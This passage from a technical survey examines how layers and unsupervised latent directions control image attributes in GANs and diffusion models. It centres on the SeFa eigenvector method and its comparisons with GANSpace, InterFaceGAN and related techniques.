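That difference is harder to identify, because a classifier might give a higher score for indoor lighting when the walls have turned yellow. $\Delta s$ also leaves out decreases in the score, so it isn't an average causal effect in the usual sense. The user study helps because people judged the edits directly. It supports the order of the layers, but not the detailed ranking of 102 attributes.

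Yang and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate classifiers lead to poor boundaries and that a linear SVM cannot capture curved boundaries. Their layout estimator also works only on indoor scenes, so the method cannot change the layout of a church seen from outside.

### Later tests in diffusion models

In a GAN, resolution increases with depth, so these experiments don't show whether resolution or depth determines what a layer controls. Stable Diffusion 1.4 makes it possible to separate the two because its network, a U-Net, shrinks the image grid from 64 × 64 to 8 × 8 and then enlarges it again, which puts the coarsest layers in the middle.

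Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *P+*, gave different prompts to different layers of this network. When the coarse layers received "green lizard" and the fine layers "red cube", the model drew a red lizard. For 64 pairs of prompts, they then switched the 16 layers that read the prompt from the first prompt to the second, starting with the coarsest. They used CLIP to measure how well the images matched each prompt. The object changed once the coarse layers had switched, but the colour changed fully only when the finest layers had switched too. Style fell in between. In this model, resolution predicts a layer's role better than depth does.

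A similar order appears over the many steps a diffusion model takes to build an image. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4. These networks break a model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers changed the features for an object to try to confine it to one quarter of the picture. This worked 80% of the time early in the process, 35% in the middle and 23% at the end, compared with 25% by chance. They set the edit strength ten times higher early on than in the middle, which may explain some of the gap, although the weaker edits already distorted the image without moving the object.

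Style edits worked best in the middle, where 93% succeeded, compared with 69% early and 78% late. An edit counted as a success if it increased CLIP similarity to the target style by any amount, so an edit with random effects might succeed about half the time. In the examples, early style edits rearranged the scene without adding the style, much as a colour direction at StyleGAN's bottom layers changed only the layout.

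The evidence for an order of layers is weaker in newer image generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which use transformers and lack the U-Net's changes of resolution. In *Stable Flow*, Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024) bypassed each layer of FLUX in turn on 64 prompts, measured how much the image changed, and found no simple relation between a layer's position and its importance. The ten most important of the 57 layers, as *DiFuse* (2026) lists them, include 0–2, 17, 18, 25, 28 and 53. The kind of change a layer makes may still depend on its position. In the examples from *Stable Flow*, bypassing layer 18 altered structure and identity, while bypassing layer 56 altered texture, which fits the pattern found in older generators.

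*HierarchicalPrune* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Removing three blocks (a transformer's layers) from the first ten or so changed the structure of the image, while removing three after block 30 mainly affected finer details. The evidence was a few example images.

The largest of these tests partly contradicts the GAN results. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three transformer models in *TexTailor* with 633 prompts about colour, shape and spatial relations. They removed each block, blanked out its text input or doubled the strength of that input. Broad content depended on earlier blocks and fine detail on later ones, but the effects on colour, shape and spatial relations varied across the blocks in much the same way. In the StyleGAN scene model that Yang and colleagues tested, colour and layout were controlled at opposite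 ends of the network. The tests are not quite equivalent, since blanking out the text shows where a model takes in an instruction about colour, which may be well before it renders the colour.

Results for layout also vary with the model and the type of edit. In video generation, *Latent Space Jam* (2026) reports better control of layout from layers 0–20 than from layers 20–40. *AttnRouter* (2026) places structural control in layers 30–45 of a 60-layer image editor, and only during the early steps. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) compares FLUX with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and finds that the blocks linked to a given attribute in one model do not correspond to those in the other. Editing a transformer by layer therefore requires repeating the layer test for that model.

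## Finding directions without labels with SeFa

InterFaceGAN and the scene study both start from a classifier, and classifiers exist for only a small share of the concepts a generator might control. Both methods also require sampled images, which adds work, especially for rare attributes, and a different sample can give a different boundary. Shen and Zhou avoided both problems by calculating directions from the generator's weights alone.

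### From weights to directions

A generator first multiplies the latent code by a matrix and adds a constant:

$$y = Az + b$$

Moving the code to $z + \alpha n$ gives

$$y' = A(z + \alpha n) + b = y + \alpha A n$$

The added term $\alpha A n$ does not contain $z$, so at this stage an edit is the same for every image. If $An$ is zero, the edit has no effect at all. Shen and Zhou look for the opposite case, the unit vector that makes $An$ as long as possible:

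$$n^* = \arg\max_{n^T n = 1} \|An\|^2$$

The squared length equals $n^T A^T A n$. Adding a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$2A^T A n - 2\lambda n = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A^T A n = \lambda n$$

Every solution is therefore an eigenvector of $A^T A$, a vector that the matrix stretches without turning, and $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue, the amount of stretch. Multiplying both sides by $n^T$ gives $\|An\|^2 = \lambda$, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

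Take a small example:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^T A = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 9 and 1. A unit step moves $y$ by 3 along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and by 1 along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, so SeFa would rank the first direction higher.

To find $k$ directions, Shen and Zhou maximize the sum of $\|An_i\|^2$ over $k$ unit vectors. Their printed constraint fixes only the vectors' lengths, so the sum is largest when all $k$ vectors are copies of the top eigenvector. In the example, using $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ twice scores 18, while the two different eigenvectors score 10. Shen and Zhou get distinct directions by instead taking the eigenvectors with the $k$ largest eigenvalues. Requiring the vectors to be perpendicular would not be enough to identify these eigenvectors, because every perpendicular pair in the example scores 10. Choosing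 the vectors one at a time does identify them, if each maximizes $\|An\|^2$ among unit vectors perpendicular to those already chosen.

The resulting changes in $y$ are also perpendicular, since $(An_i)^T(An_j) = \lambda_j n_i^T n_j = 0$. In the preprint, Shen and Zhou expected this to keep the corresponding concepts separate. That was optimistic, because the later layers are all nonlinear and can mix these changes.

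### Choosing the matrix and naming the directions

PGGAN has only one matrix to choose, that of its first layer, while StyleGAN has one for every layer. Shen and Zhou stack the matrices of whichever layers they want to study. Since

$$A^T A = \sum_l A_l^T A_l$$

a direction ranks highly if its total effect on the selected layers is large. For BigGAN, they combine the first-layer matrix with the layer-by-layer ones and leave out the columns that multiply the class information.

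The preprint also mentions scaling each row of $A$ to length one before the calculation. Every output of the first step then counts equally, even if the trained weights make some respond much more than others. Strictly, then, SeFa maximises the change in a rescaled $y$.

The calculation takes less than a second per model and produces a ranked list of unnamed vectors. A person then moves some images along each vector and labels it by what changes. Shen and Zhou built an interface with sliders for this. In a model of cars, directions in the bottom layers turned the car, those in the middle layers changed its shape and those in the top layers changed its colour, the same order Yang and colleagues had found in rooms. Other directions made a cat sit up or gave a face different styles of fringe, which a yes-or-no label could not describe.

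Ten annotators examined the top 50 directions for each of three groups of layers in five models. Shen and Zhou report each result as a pair of counts, such as 22/34 for the top layers of the car model. According to the caption, the first number counts directions with an obvious effect and the second counts meaningful ones. That would leave 12 directions in the car model with a meaning but no obvious effect. The first number is never larger than the second in any of the 15 pairs, so the caption has probably swapped them. With the labels reversed, the totals for the five models are:

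| Layers | Directions tested | Obvious change | Meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom (0–1) | 250 | 61 | 60 |
| Middle (2–5) | 250 | 120 | 93 |
| Top (6 and above) | 250 | 220 | 170 |

On this reading, about 80% of the directions with a visible effect had a recognisable meaning. Most of the bottom-layer directions had no noticeable effect. The study did not compare SeFa's directions with random ones, so it cannot show how much of the success is due to SeFa.

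### Comparison with InterFaceGAN

Shen and Zhou moved 2,000 PGGAN faces along each SeFa direction and re-scored them. The last column gives the change that InterFaceGAN's direction produced in the attribute it was meant to edit:

| SeFa direction | Pose | Gender | Age | Glasses | Smile | InterFaceGAN, same attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
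| Gender | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Age | −0.07 | −0.25 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Glasses | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 | 0.24 |
| Smile | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.15 | −0.16 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

SeFa nearly matches the supervised method for pose and gender but is clearly weaker for the other attributes. Its "gender" direction also ages people more than its "age" direction does.

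The gender and glasses rows are identical because both attributes matched the same eigenvector. Shen and Zhou explain in the preprint that they named the directions for this test by comparing each InterFaceGAN direction with all the SeFa ones and picking the closest. The published paper has the same two identical rows, but there they write that age and glasses share a direction. That is true of StyleGAN's W space, where they match both to one eigenvector in the preprint, but the table is about PGGAN.

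Some of these matches were much closer than others. In PGGAN, the cosine between the SeFa and InterFaceGAN directions was 0.96 for pose and 0.84 for gender, but 0.48 for glasses and 0.31 for smile. SeFa cannot reproduce both InterFaceGAN's age and gender directions exactly, because those two overlap and SeFa's directions are always perpendicular to each other.

Shen and Zhou conclude that SeFa fails to find a glasses direction in PGGAN because glasses do not change the image enough. This is plausible, but the link between glasses, age and masculinity in PGGAN's faces may matter as much, because SeFa has no labels to separate them. In StyleGAN, Shen and Zhou do show SeFa edits that add or remove glasses.

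### Other methods without labels

*GANSpace* (2020), by Erik Härkönen and colleagues, uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of data points varies most. For StyleGAN, it draws many random codes, converts them to W and applies PCA to the results. PCA would be useless in Z, where codes vary equally in every direction, so for generators without a W space, GANSpace applies it to the output of an early layer and uses regression to find the matching directions in Z.

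On StyleGAN faces, Shen and Zhou report re-scoring results of 0.38 for SeFa and 0.33 for GANSpace. People preferred SeFa's edits 59% of the time. Image quality was nearly equal, with Fréchet inception distances of 7.36 for SeFa and 7.43 for GANSpace. The preprint's comparison on PGGAN is much more lopsided, but there Shen and Zhou applied PCA directly to codes in Z, which GANSpace does not do for such a model. Their comparison in W is fairer. SeFa came closer than PCA to InterFaceGAN's directions for all five attributes except age.

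Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, train the directions instead of calculating them. Their method, which later papers call LatentDiscovery, has two parts that learn together: a matrix whose columns are the candidate directions, and a network called the reconstructor. Each training step works as follows:

1. Generate an image from a random code.
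2. Pick one of the directions and a step size between −6 and 6, and generate a second image from the shifted code.
3. Show both images to the reconstructor, which has to guess the direction and the step size.
4. Adjust the reconstructor and the directions to reduce the error.

Directions that produce similar changes are hard to tell apart, so training pushes them towards different effects. Training also involves guessing the step size, because otherwise a direction could be made easy to recognise by turning every image into the same picture, which is useless for editing. Voynov and Babenko used the method to find a direction in BigGAN that removes the background, an effect nobody had thought to look for. They then used this direction to make training data for a network that picks out the main object in a photograph.

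InfoGAN instead builds the factors in during training, by rewarding the generator when a second network can recover certain input numbers from the image. Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with a PGGAN trained this way. In their examples, turning the head in the InfoGAN version also changed the hair colour. InfoGAN users also have to choose the number of factors in advance and retrain the model to add more.

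### SeFa as principal component analysis

Zhang and Schomaker (2022), in *OptGAN*, argue that SeFa is approximately PCA with the rows of the weight matrix as the data points. PCA finds the eigenvectors of

$$\frac{1}{m-1}(A - \bar{A})^T(A - \bar{A})$$

where $m$ is the number of rows and $\bar{A}$ contains the mean of each column. The constant in front does not affect the eigenvectors, so the main difference from $A^T A$ is the subtraction of the means. It can matter a great deal. In the two-by-two example, both columns have a mean of 1.5, and subtracting it makes $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ the top direction and reduces the effect of $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ to zero. The approximation is good only if the column means are close to zero, which is more likely in a trained matrix with thousands of rows.

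SeFa also has a more direct link with GANSpace. If the entries of $z$ are independent with variance one, the covariance of $y$ is $AA^T$, and its principal axes are the vectors $An$ for SeFa's directions $n$. Applying PCA to the first layer's output and mapping the axes back to $z$ therefore gives SeFa's directions, apart from the row scaling and sampling error. Consistent with this, Zhang and Schomaker used 10,000 samples of the first layer's output in DiverGAN, a text-to-image GAN, and found that SeFa, GANSpace and ordinary PCA gave almost identical directions, some with the sign reversed.

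The equivalence does not hold in StyleGAN. If the codes in W have covariance $C$, then $y$ has covariance $A C A^T$. GANSpace uses only $C$, while SeFa uses only $A$. SeFa may therefore return a direction that strongly affects the layers but along which real codes hardly vary, so even a moderate step leaves the region the generator was trained on.

PCA makes directions uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. Zhang and Schomaker replaced it with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent components. Two judges compared edits of 100 faces and preferred the new method to SeFa for smiles and hair. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, made the same replacement in GANSpace and also found better separated edits.

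### Is a large change a meaningful one?

SeFa assumes that a large change in $y$ leads to a large change in the content of the image. This assumption fits smiling poorly, because a smile alters only a small part of the face. The closest match to InterFaceGAN's smile direction was the 21st eigenvector in PGGAN and the 38th in StyleGAN, so a user who checked only the first 20 would miss it.

Faces have no agreed list of underlying factors, which makes the assumption hard to test on them. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, used artificial datasets whose factors are known, such as the colour of a wall or the angle of an object. They trained StyleGAN2 on each dataset and took ten directions from each method. They then trained an encoder to read an image's position along those directions and calculated the mutual information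 gap. For each true factor, this measures how much more the best coordinate reveals about it than the second best does. Higher is better:

| Method | Cars3D | 3D Shapes | MPI3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeFa | 0.137 | 0.216 | 0.198 | 0.448 |
| GANSpace | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.160 | 0.190 |
| LatentDiscovery | 0.107 | 0.160 | 0.073 | 0.140 |
| DeepSpectral | 0.098 | 0.398 | 0.155 | 0.352 |

SeFa did well overall, although its biggest lead over GANSpace, on Isaac3D, comes from a single trained generator. The limit of ten directions may have put LatentDiscovery at a disadvantage, since it has no ranking from which to pick the best ones.

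The comparison with DeepSpectral, Khrulkov and colleagues' own method, tests SeFa's assumption most directly. DeepSpectral finds the directions that most change a deeper layer's output, using the layer's derivatives at one reference code. If SeFa's main weakness were that it ignores later layers, DeepSpectral should usually outperform it. DeepSpectral did clearly better on 3D Shapes but had lower averages than SeFa on the other three datasets. The first step therefore seems a reasonable guide, at least in these simple scenes.

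SeFa's results on faces are weaker. *Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models* (2021) scored edits of age, smile, baldness and blonde hair by how well they left other attributes alone. SeFa scored 0.534, between GANSpace at 0.517 and LatentDiscovery at 0.549. The paper's own method, which trains directions by contrasting the changes they cause, scored 0.591. *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (2024) reports that SeFa's age direction also changed gender and identity, and that its baldness direction added a beard, but it judged this from sample images and proposes a competing method. SeFa also did worse in a user study in *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them* (2022), which compared edits to StyleSpace channels with SeFa and GANSpace. The StyleSpace edits were rated 49% better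 separated than those of the closest competitor.

### The same directions by another route

Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli independently found the same directions in *GAN "Steerability" Without Optimization* (December 2020). They used singular value decomposition, which factors the weight matrix as $A = USV^T$. The columns of $V$ are the eigenvectors of $A^T A$, and the entries of $S$ are the square roots of the eigenvalues, 3 and 1 in the small example.

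For a large BigGAN, SeFa's calculation took 327 milliseconds, compared with 14 hours for GANSpace, mostly for the regression, and 10 hours for LatentDiscovery. In the sample images, random directions tended to change size, position and pose together, while SeFa's directions each had one main effect. The samples exclude directions whose effect differed between classes, so they show SeFa's most favourable results.

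Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues could also calculate some directions for a chosen purpose, again without labels. The first layer's output is a small grid, so shifting the grid sideways should roughly shift the picture. If the matrix $P$ performs the shift, the latent step that comes closest to it on average is

$$q = (A^T D^2 A)^{-1} A^T D^2 (P - I)\, b$$

where $D$ ignores the cells that the shift leaves empty. The formula contains $b$ because that is the average output of the first layer. Zooming works in the same way. This gives a direction with a known name, but only for changes that make sense on a coarse grid.

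They also dealt with long edits, which distort the image if the code moves in a straight line. Random codes with many entries nearly all have about the same length. The part of BigGAN's code that enters the first layer has 20 numbers in the 128-pixel model, so its typical length is $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$. A perpendicular step of 5 makes it about 6.7, a length that training hardly ever produced. A great-circle path keeps the length fixed:

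$$z(\theta) = \|z_0\|\,(u\cos\theta + v\sin\theta)$$

Here $z_0$ is the starting code, $v$ is the editing direction and $u$ is the unit vector along the part of $z_0$ perpendicular to $v$. The path ends naturally at $\theta = 90°$, where the code is $\|z_0\|v$ and everything else stored in the edited part of the code is gone. The picture keeps much of its character only because BigGAN's other layers receive other parts of the code, which stay unchanged.

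This loss causes side effects along the path. Zooming in on a dog along a great circle also moves it to the centre, since BigGAN's large dogs are usually centred. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues reduced the problem with a smaller circle, which changes the code only along the zoom direction and the direction with the weakest effect. For Labradors, the average sideways shift was 0.01, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for the other paths, though the zoom was slightly weaker. Both kinds of circle can use a SeFa direction in Z, but they do not carry over directly to W, where codes do not lie near a sphere.

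### Zhou's open problems and later work

In the 2021 tutorial, Zhou listed three unsolved problems for unsupervised methods: how to evaluate the results, how to label each direction, and how to improve disentanglement while a GAN is training.

Datasets with known factors help with evaluation, but they are far simpler than photographs. Labelling still depends largely on people. *SCALEX* (2025) criticises unsupervised methods for diffusion models for this reason, since manual inspection limits how many directions anyone can study. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) automates part of the work. It collects candidate directions in StyleGAN2's StyleSpace, uses a vision-language model to select those whose edits seem meaningful, and transfers those edits to a diffusion model. Such a filter can discard meaningless directions, but it cannot recover a concept like glasses if no candidate direction captures it.

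*Householder Projector for Unsupervised Latent Semantics Discovery* (2023) addresses the third problem by changing the matrix that methods like SeFa decompose. It replaces StyleGAN's projection matrices with low-rank orthogonal ones, so only a limited number of directions have any effect, and each of their effects is substantial. Fine-tuning took 1% of the original training steps and separated attributes better without loss of image quality.

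SeFa's directions also act on the whole picture. *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs* (2022) addresses this with ReSeFa, which needs only a rough box around, say, the mouth in one generated image. Like SeFa, ReSeFa solves an eigenvector problem and needs no labels.

The technique has also been applied to newer models. When no labels are available, *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) applies singular value decomposition to the image representations of large pretrained vision models. It warns that the resulting directions show where the representations vary most and may not match human concepts, so the user still has to generate images along each one to find out what it does.
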